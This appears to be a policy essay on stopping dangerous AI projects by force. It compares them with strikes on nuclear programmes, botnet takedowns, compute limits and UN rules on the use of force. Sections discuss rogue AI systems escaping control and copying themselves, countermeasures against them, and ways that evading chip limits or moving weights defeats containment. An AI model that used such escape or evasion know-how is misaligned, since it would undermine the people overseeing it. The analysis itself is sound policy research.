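On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) at a remote meeting led by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United Kingdom, France and Japan had not signed the September call, while Germany signed that call but not this declaration. The United States and China signed neither. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers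 were absent from the declaration's signatories.

The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. All signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and to share warnings of serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

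Even a voluntary warning system could have helped in July, when Hugging Face didn't know for days whose agents had attacked it. Both Hugging Face and OpenAI have now signed. The companies also promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes a copy that has escaped to somebody else's machines.

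## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

An attack on a weapons programme can end it, delay it, or make the government behind it try harder. MIRI's treaty and MAIM both depend on force causing at least a useful delay. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as an example of a method that worked, but 17 months later international inspectors still could not say where Iran's most dangerous uranium was.

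According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, governments have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. Nearly all the targets belonged to states without nuclear weapons. The exception was Israel's Dimona plant, which Iraq targeted with missiles in 1991 but did not hit. The record is therefore a poor guide to what would follow an attack on an AI project in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

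### Who attacks, and how well it works

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made an attack more likely. An attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. Fox and colleagues reproduced these figures in 2020 using the original data and code.

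Statistically, fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold attackers back, but some individual decisions suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann writes that India called off a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and that the United States decided against attacking Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because the military consequences looked too severe. A statistical test can easily miss such motives, because the rivals a government fears most are often the ones best able to retaliate.

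*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did worse, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. There were only two peacetime attacks, on Iraq and Syria, so the finding about them rests more on those two histories than on statistics.

The wartime cases show how much effort a short delay can take. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943 and set production back by a few months. Saboteurs then had to sink a ferry in 1944 to stop Germany from moving the heavy water out. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed others. Two years later, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment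 plant that had survived the war largely intact.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when the legal case for attacking is weakest. A coalition that wanted to stop an AI model before it was trained would have the same difficulty.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. For two decades, most people who discussed the raid called it a success.

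Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls that claim misleading at best. In 2004, Jeremy Tamsett made the most careful case, arguing that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that this proved too difficult to finish before the 1991 war.

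This case depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) collects the estimates, which differ by a factor of 25. Reiter estimates that even a very advanced bomb would need 5 kg, and the last column shows that amount divided by each estimate.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
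|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi programme | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | about 1 kg | about 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to make and remove the plutonium without the inspectors noticing. Reiter reports that producing enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. The reactor would have used noticeably more fuel, which France supplied. He concludes that the reactor Israel destroyed would never have given Iraq a bomb, and that Iraq would have had no weapon by 1991 in any case, because its scientists hadn't solved the design problems.

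Reiter's argument relies heavily on France and the inspectors. The inspectors later missed Iraq's secret programme, though watching a declared reactor is much easier than finding a hidden site. Israel could not be sure in 1981 that France would cut off Iraq, a paying customer.

Saddam Hussein had imprisoned his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979. Three months after the raid on Osirak, he brought Jafar back, and later put him in charge of a secret programme. According to figures Reiter cites, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the secret work continued elsewhere.

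In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) reconstructed Iraq's nuclear programme from new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar and other scientists. She found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Despite great inefficiency, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb ten years later.

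Whether Iraq had a weapons programme before the raid depends partly on what counts as a programme. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Saddam had the ambition, but that the work was "directionless and disorganized". The Iraqi scientist Imad Khadduri told Ynetnews that he and his colleagues had only been "dabbling" until the raid, and that the order to make a bomb came soon afterwards. Former Iraqi scientists have a reason to make their early work sound harmless, but American officials had reached similar conclusions without relying on them. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) reports that the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid might have done more harm than good. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the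 raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

Iraq had one working centrifuge by August 1990 and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb a few years later, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two by 1995. Then Saddam invaded Kuwait, and the resulting war and inspections ended the programme. Iraq therefore failed to get the bomb in good part because of a blunder that Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

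An attack on a nuclear programme can bring the bomb closer if the government responds by working faster. Suppose a programme has *R* years of work left at its present pace, an attack destroys *L* years of work, and the government then works *k* times as fast. The bomb arrives after (*R* + *L*)/*k* years instead of *R*, so the attack delays it only if *L* is greater than (*k* − 1)*R*. If ten years of work are left and the attack destroys three, a government that can't speed up gets the bomb three years later. One that doubles its pace gets it after six and a half years, three and a half years sooner than without the attack. Iraq's staff grew more than seventeenfold, but so much of the effort was wasted that its pace must have risen far less.

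### Al-Kibar, Stuxnet and other sabotage

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to limit what inspectors could learn, and is not known to have built another. This is the clearest case of a strike that ended a programme. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, explains in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that such a strike can work when the target lacks the scientists to rebuild. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway, so it is hard to credit the strike for Syria's lack of a reactor much beyond the first few years.

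In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests why the attacks on Syria and Iraq had different results. A state with very little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A state partway to making its own nuclear fuel could either give up or rebuild. A state that has already mastered fuel production can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. She put Iran in this last group and warned that an attack could lead it to get a bomb sooner.

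Sabotage has a weaker record, though it usually provokes a milder response. Ramberg thinks cyberattacks on Iran's centrifuges, the best known being the Stuxnet worm, delayed its nuclear programme by only months. Iran did not shut out inspectors in response, whereas it did after the 2025 bombing. Ramberg also finds that killing scientists had no material effect on Iraq's programme and apparently none on Iran's.

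The effect of even a simple act of sabotage can be hard to judge. In April 1979 somebody blew up parts of Osirak's core at a French factory just before they were due to ship. TIME's *Attack* reported that the damage delayed delivery by two years, but Ramberg says the attempt failed.

### Iran from June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme looked like a poor target long before anyone bombed it. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) pointed out that Israel had needed to hit only one site in Iraq and one in Syria, whereas Iran had spread its programme over many. Iran might also have had undiscovered sites, and it had the people to rebuild without foreign suppliers.

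Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with raids on Iran's main nuclear sites. The fighting lasted 12 days. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) and UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* describe the damage:

- At Fordow, the main plant for enriching uranium to 60 percent, bombs designed to penetrate the ground left craters above the underground halls. Later strikes hit access roads and an entrance.
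- At Natanz, American bombs made two holes above underground halls used for enrichment and storage.
- At Isfahan, the attacks damaged the plant that converts uranium into the form centrifuges need.
- At Arak, they hit a heavy-water reactor that held no nuclear material.

By the eleventh day the attacks had killed about 430 people in Iran, most of them civilians, and Iranian missiles had killed 25 in Israel.

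President Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" Iran's three main nuclear facilities. A preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the damage was limited and had set Iran's programme back by months, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the finding as low-confidence. IAEA head Rafael Grossi called the damage severe but not total. Michigan Public's *U.N. nuclear watchdog says Iran could enrich uranium again* reports that he thought Iran could have a few sets of centrifuges enriching uranium within months. Grossi also thought Iran might have moved its enriched uranium before the strikes. Trump said it had not, arguing that the material was too heavy and dangerous to move.

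Inspectors could have settled much of this, but Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the war. It later let inspectors visit nearly all the facilities that had not been attacked, but none of the bombed ones. The agency had last verified Iran's highly enriched uranium a few days before the first strikes, although its guidelines call for checking such material every month. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

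Press accounts of the IAEA's 2026 reports mention no rebuilding of the bombed plants. This is only weak evidence that none has taken place, because the agency has had to rely on commercial satellite images. In February these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm its purpose.

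On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) describes the IAEA's next report, in June, as almost unchanged from the one the agency had circulated the day before the war, and three months of war had not revealed where Iran's uranium was.

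It is unclear whether the attackers hit nuclear sites again in 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports that they did but doesn't name the sites. Reuters' account of the June report mentions only sites hit in 2025 and describes no new damage. A strike on a building without declared nuclear material might explain both accounts, but neither confirms this.

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. On 13 November Grossi reported that the agency had been without continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the uranium's location and state, for more than a year. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the missing material also included 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. Grossi could not rule out that Iran had diverted some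 of it. He asked for gradual steps towards normal monitoring, but Iran ruled out regular inspections for now. Talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had never got under way, and Trump had suggested the day before that he didn't need a deal.

### Inspectors and targets

Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and that its enemies have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for air strikes. Military action followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026. The timing alone proves little, since the United States had already gathered a large fleet near Iran before the February report. But inspectors know things that would be useful to an attacker. After the bombing of Natanz, the IAEA could say what contamination was likely because it knew what the underground halls had contained.

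In November the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which made Iran's argument easier to believe. Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised in a letter that his staff would try to protect confidential information. But a government hiding uranium would make the same argument whether or not it feared air strikes.

The strikes heavily damaged Iran's equipment, but outsiders lost most of what they knew about its uranium as a result. This looks like a bad exchange. Iran knows how to make centrifuges, and most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done at low concentrations, so a stock already at 60 percent needs relatively little more. Iran might be able to finish enriching it in a small plant that nobody has found.

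Breakout time is how long Iran would take to reach a bomb after deciding to break the rules. Outsiders need it to be longer than the time they take to notice and respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that Iran's breakout time was one month before the strikes and that inspectors, who came almost daily, would have noticed within a week. Other governments would then have had about three weeks to act. If bombing lengthens the breakout time to a year but nobody notices for 14 months, those governments have no time to act.

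The attackers have their own spies and satellites and may know more than the IAEA, but the reward suggests that they don't know enough.

If inspectors one day find and weigh all 440.9 kg of the uranium, they will know that none of it is missing. Losing track of an AI model would be harder to repair, because even if inspectors found its weights, other copies could still exist.

### What would have happened without the attack

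Fuhrmann's list of attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out allows a rough comparison. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa in the 1970s, and India nearly bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. All five target countries went on to have nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Iraq and Syria, which Israel bombed in peacetime, never got them.

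This record doesn't show that bombing works. Governments tend to attack when they can destroy the target in one raid and survive the response, so they leave alone the larger programmes and the more dangerous opponents, which were the most likely to succeed anyway. War may also explain why the Iraqi and Syrian programmes failed, since Iraq lost a war and Syria fell into civil war.

The effect of the strikes on Iran may be even harder to judge. As of November 2026 Iran is not known to have a bomb, and supporters can credit the strikes for that. But the IAEA and Western governments say Iran's organised weapons programme ended in 2003, so perhaps it would not have built a bomb by now even without the strikes. If Iran tests a weapon next year, critics will say the strikes drove it to, and supporters will answer that the test would have come sooner without them.

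Attacks on one country's nuclear programme may also influence whether other governments seek a bomb. The strategist Matthew Kroenig argued after the 2025 strikes on Iran that leaders everywhere must now expect an illegal nuclear programme to end in a confrontation with the American military. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* rejects this. A government would have no reason to announce that watching Iran had led it to give up the idea of a bomb, and it would have strong reason to hide a decision that it needed one.

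## Whether an AI capability can be destroyed or contained from outside

The strikes on Iran wrecked equipment but not the knowledge of how to replace it. An attack on an AI project would have the same limit, and the owner could also keep copies of the weights in several places. The attacker's gain depends on how long the owner needs to replace the losses and whether the model was already finished.

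### Data centres in a war

There was little evidence about how commercial data centres would fare in a war until Iranian drones hit some in the Gulf in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. Iranian drones and missiles hit Amazon's sites several times during the war, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

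Amazon groups its data centres into regions. On 30 April, two months after the first strikes, its regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain could not support customers' applications, and the company had stopped billing for them. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly half a year.

Data centres usually stand above ground and depend on power and cooling equipment that is hard to protect, so an attacker can stop the computers without hitting them. To attack data centres, Iran did not need the kind of bomb that the United States used on the underground halls at Fordow.

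The Gulf strikes are only a loose analogy for coalition action. They hit general cloud services, and Amazon had to plan repairs in places that Iran might strike again. After a single raid in peacetime, an owner could start rebuilding much sooner. But a frontier training cluster contains thousands of scarce chips, and replacing them could take longer than repairing a building if the coalition also controlled the chip supply.

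The delay also depends on how many sites the owner has. Suppose a developer has five equal data centres and needs three months to train a model using all of them. If an attack destroys one, training takes a little under four months. If it destroys four, training takes 15 months on the last one, a delay of a year, assuming the developer can't rent computers elsewhere.

### What the owner still has

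Model weights are much easier to save than buildings. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could send it to another country in about two and a quarter hours. Any warning before a strike would probably give the owner enough time to copy the weights elsewhere. This complicates both MAIM, whose escalation ladder relies on warnings, and MIRI's treaty, under which states would try sanctions before force.

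Developers also save the weights regularly during training. If they keep those files at another site, an attack destroys only the progress since the last save, but they still need working chips to finish training the model.

The methods survive too. A team that has already trained a model knows which experiments failed, so its second attempt would probably cost less than the first. Killing scientists had little effect on Iraq's or Iran's nuclear programmes, and AI researchers have far more published work to draw on than nuclear weapons designers do.

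### Criminal networks that came back

Police have more experience than armies in trying to get rid of software. They have targeted botnets, for example, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely.

Emotet was a botnet that spread through spam email. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities in eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Ukraine, had taken control of its servers in January 2021. On 25 April they uninstalled Emotet from all the infected computers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that it was running again almost ten months after the January operation.

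The botnet TrickBot lost 94 percent of its core servers in October 2020. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the following 11 months, and then noticed that TrickBot had started to spread the Emotet botnet.

The criminal group LockBit rented out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized its servers in February 2024. LockBit had a new website within a week, but it recovered less well than Emotet. In May, the agency said the number of affiliates, the criminals who used LockBit's software, had fallen from 194 to 69. By then, police had named the group's leader and obtained records about the affiliates, which gave the affiliates a good reason to leave.

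The most careful measurements concern websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim offline by flooding its connection with traffic. On 19 December 2018 the FBI announced that it had seized 15 of their web addresses and arrested three operators. One service reopened under an address it had registered in June but never used. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that this address was among the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) explains that seizing the websites did not help victims, because the machines that amplify the attacks probably stayed online.

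In 2019 Collier, Thomas and colleagues gave the FBI more credit in *Booting the Booters*. They used five years of attack records from decoy machines that attackers mistook for servers they could exploit. They compared the number of attacks after each police action with the number expected from the season and earlier trend. Attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks after the December operation. They also fell for 13 weeks after the owner of the hacking forum HackForums closed its market for these services, following a phone call with an FBI agent.

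Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing 48 services, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized 11, nine of them for the second time. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the results in four separate sets of attack records covering two years and logged visits to the seized addresses.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
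| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20 to 40 percent fewer, for at most about six weeks | no statistically significant effect |

Even the effect of the December operation may be overstated, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. In December, 88 percent of the seized web addresses had been bought from American registrars, but by May the share had fallen to 69 percent. The numbers are small, but operators apparently learned from the December operation and moved some of their business away from companies that American police could reach.

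The December operation did have some lasting results. Twenty-three services never came back, and those that returned drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. Some operators decided the work was too risky, and one advertised himself for hire as a programmer.

The software and the demand for it survived the takedowns, but fear of arrest drove at least some people out of the business for good. A coalition acting against a hostile state couldn't rely on that fear, because the state would protect its engineers. The coalition would also lack the help that American companies gave the police. However, these criminal services need little hardware, unlike frontier AI training, so the takedowns are a better guide to what would happen to a finished model than to a project still in training.

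### How a limit on computing weakens

A coalition that can't erase methods may try to make them useless by restricting chips. MIRI's treaty takes this approach. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside inspected sites. The protection weakens as methods improve, at a rate that can be roughly estimated.

At the chip speed that the treaty's drafters assume, 16 H100s would reach the ceiling in about two years. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data during training, and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a more realistic figure. Sixteen H100s then need

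10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the ceiling. Few people would wait that long for a model that was ordinary when they started.

Suppose better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. After two years, the capability would need one ninth as much computing, so the same 16 chips could produce it in about 200 days.

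The rate of improvement is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is slightly slower than a threefold cut each year, and the ends of the range correspond to yearly cuts of 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The table gives the number of days that 16 H100s would need at each rate.

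| Yearly cut in computing needed | Start now | Start in 1 year | Start in 2 years | Start in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1,800 | 1,000 | 550 | 170 |
| 3-fold | 1,800 | 600 | 200 | 22 |
| 5.3-fold | 1,800 | 340 | 65 | 2 |

A cheat can therefore finish in less than five years by waiting for better methods before starting to train. At the threefold rate, waiting two years and then training for 200 days takes about two and a half years in total, half the time needed to start at once and stick with today's methods. With the best starting date, the cheat would finish in about three and a half years at the slow rate and just under two at the fast one.

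To keep the wait at five years, the coalition would have to cut the permitted number of chips as fast as the methods improved. At the threefold rate, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years, and inspectors would then be looking for single workstations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem and expect models trained at the ceiling to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

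But the table concerns a capability that 10^24 FLOP can already produce, and a more dangerous one might need far more. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. Sixteen H100s would need about 5,000 years. Before the same chips could do the job in 200 days, methods would have to improve for more than eight years at the threefold rate, about 15 years at the slow rate, or five and a half years at the fast rate. A chip limit can therefore usefully delay a capability well beyond the present frontier, though not necessarily for the decades MIRI thinks may be needed.

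The calculation leaves out several factors that could lengthen these times. The past rate of improvement came from a large, well-funded industry that tested its ideas on many chips, so a halt that restricted research and confined most people to 16 chips would probably slow improvement a good deal. Some methods may also help only at large scale, so a small cluster might gain less from them than the average suggests. And the study measured how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to how fast the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability falls.

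Other omissions make the estimated times too long. Someone breaking the treaty might link several hidden clusters, and ten of them would cut 200 days to 20 if they could work together without losing efficiency. A developer could also start from a model whose weights are already public, or train a new model on the answers of an existing one, and avoid much of the computation. Models can often do better on a hard problem if they run for longer, which raises capability without further training. Chips will also improve, although the treaty accounts for this by counting capacity in H100-equivalents.

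Research restrictions therefore matter more to the treaty than they may first appear. If methods stopped improving, the 16-chip limit would remain largely effective for years. If the restrictions failed, inspectors could find every large data centre and still lose control of the capability.

### When in a model's life the attack comes

An attack is most likely to work while a model is still in training and the owner needs many chips. The Gulf strikes suggest that an attack could delay the model by several months, and a coalition could extend the delay by cutting off replacement chips or attacking again. The attacks would probably not stop the owner from eventually finishing the model, because the owner would keep the methods, the staff and most of the saved progress. The owner might also respond by working faster, as Iraq did after Osirak.

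Once a single owner has a finished model, destroying the owner's data centres mainly limits how many copies can run. How much that helps depends on the hazard. If the danger is a large number of AI systems doing research to design their own successors, the owner needs enormous numbers of chips, and an attack that disabled them would remove most of the danger until they were running again. If the danger is expert help with a biological weapon, one copy may be enough, and many large models can each run on a single server, which the owner could put in almost any office building.

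The attacker would also have trouble knowing whether it had destroyed every copy of the model. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal a current American model. If they are right, an attacker that destroyed every copy in the owner's possession might still leave one in a third country, perhaps without the owner knowing. Deletion is much more feasible, though still not certain, if the owner agrees to it, opens its systems to inspectors and tells them who has had access.

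Force is close to useless against a model whose weights the developer has published, because a coalition cannot identify everyone who downloaded them. Governments could order websites to stop offering the files, and the attack-for-hire takedowns suggest that this would deter some casual users. It would do little to stop a state or a competent criminal group, which needs to find the files only once. The coalition would do better to restrict large-scale use of the model and protect whatever the model threatens, for instance by repairing vulnerable software and controlling the materials for biological weapons.

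### A system that no one controls

A system that has escaped everyone's control may keep making new copies while the coalition looks for the old ones. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, examines an extreme version of this case. The system in it poses an imminent threat of catastrophe and can survive without human maintenance. Vermeer considers three measures that the United States could conceivably take by itself, at short notice and with worldwide effect:

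- Nuclear explosions in space could produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how much damage it would do without trying it. As an extreme illustration, Vermeer calculates that strong coverage of a tenth of the Earth's land might take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. The pulse might also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need for fighting the AI, while the AI recovered from backups.
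- Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together. But the internet has no central switch, so companies and governments in many countries would have to act at once, and a capable system might find routes that they had missed. Banking, traffic control and emergency services would suffer in the meantime. The shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.
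- Specialised AI tools could spread from computer to computer, either using up the processing power that the rogue system needs or finding and deleting the system itself. Vermeer thinks these are relatively more likely to work, but they are highly speculative. The tools could have whole data centres behind them, whereas the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a tool with enough independence to defeat such an opponent might itself escape control.

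Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution in the worst case, and that this makes prevention and advance planning more important. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and says that measures with less collateral damage would probably be better where governments can identify specific targets. Many incidents could be on this smaller scale, including the one at Hugging Face, which ended without an internet shutdown.

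Emotet is a hopeful precedent in one respect, since police removed it from infected computers around the world. They could do this because they had captured the servers that controlled the botnet. An AI system whose copies acted independently might have no such servers, and unlike Emotet, it could change its own behaviour while police were planning the operation.

Local measures are also quicker if governments have arranged them beforehand. Each government could disconnect or switch off machines on its own territory under its own law, so no single state would have to act globally. But a government would first want to know what it was dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to identify who or what was behind the attack so that they could shape the international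 response. Officials who mistook a rogue system for a Chinese operation might retaliate against the government whose help they most needed to switch it off.

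## Who can authorise the use of force

Officials who have correctly identified a dangerous AI project in another country still need a legal right to attack it. Strong states sometimes attack without one, but allies may then close their bases or airspace to them, neutral governments may side with the target, and other states can cite the attack to justify attacks of their own.

### The UN Charter's rules

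Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both the use of force against another state and the threat of it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. MAIM relies on governments threatening each other's data centres, so threats of air strikes under MAIM would be lawful only if the strikes themselves were.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, list three exceptions to the ban on using force. A government may consent to foreign forces acting on its territory, which would let a coalition help that government seize a company's chips. The UN Security Council may authorise force. A state may also defend itself against an armed attack.

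Before acting, the Council decides under Article 39 whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 40 lets it call for interim measures, which for AI might mean suspending a training run. Article 41 covers sanctions, and Article 42 lets it authorise force if it considers that sanctions have failed or would be inadequate. Because a threat to the peace is enough, the Council can authorise action against a danger that is still years away.

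A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council therefore can't authorise force against AI projects in the United States or China unless the government concerned allows it. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend collective action under its Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950. It can't order states to take part, and lawyers dispute whether its recommendation alone makes force lawful.

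Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The victim may ask other states for help, and must immediately report its actions to the Council. Its response must also be necessary and proportionate.

### Imminent attacks and later dangers

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done nothing excessive. Lawyers still use this Caroline test to distinguish pre-empting an imminent attack from preventing a later danger.

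Some governments think Article 51 rules out even pre-emption, because an attack has to "occur" first. The United States and Britain disagree. Far fewer governments defend preventive force without a Council mandate. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that states could pre-empt an imminent attack, but said they should bring the Council any evidence of more distant threats. The panel argued that allowing one state to decide alone to attack a distant threat would mean allowing every state to do so.

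Using force against an unfinished AI project would usually be preventive. The Caroline test requires that an attack be imminent, so it isn't enough that a large data centre might finish a dangerous training run within hours. When training begins, nobody knows whether the model will be dangerous, and its owner may not intend to attack anyone. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor before it was operating is a fairly close comparison.

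The case for pre-emption is much stronger if a government has a finished system and is about to use it to disable a rival's nuclear forces. If an AI system is already shutting down hospitals, the victim state would still have to show that the harm was serious enough to count as an armed attack. To strike another state in response, it would normally also have to show that the other state was responsible. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and would almost certainly not qualify as an armed attack.

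### Four kinds of authority

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council demanded that Iraq withdraw the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. On 29 November, Resolution 678 authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq hadn't left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The coalition began bombing within two days of the deadline and had freed Kuwait by the end of February.

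Resolution 678 also allowed force to restore peace and security in the area, and it had no end date. The United States and Britain used this to justify invading Iraq 12 years later. They argued that Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in 1991, had only suspended the permission to use force, and that Iraq revived it by breaking those terms. The Security Council had found Iraq in breach in Resolution 1441, in November 2002, and offered it a final chance to comply.

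Opponents answered that only the Council could decide to return to war. The American ambassador had assured members that Resolution 1441 contained no "hidden triggers". The United States and Britain later sought another resolution but gave up when they could not get it passed. Peter Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, advised on 7 March 2003 that there was a reasonable case for the revival argument but that a new resolution would be the safest course. Ten days later he told Parliament that the invasion would be lawful without one. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, called the war illegal in 2004.

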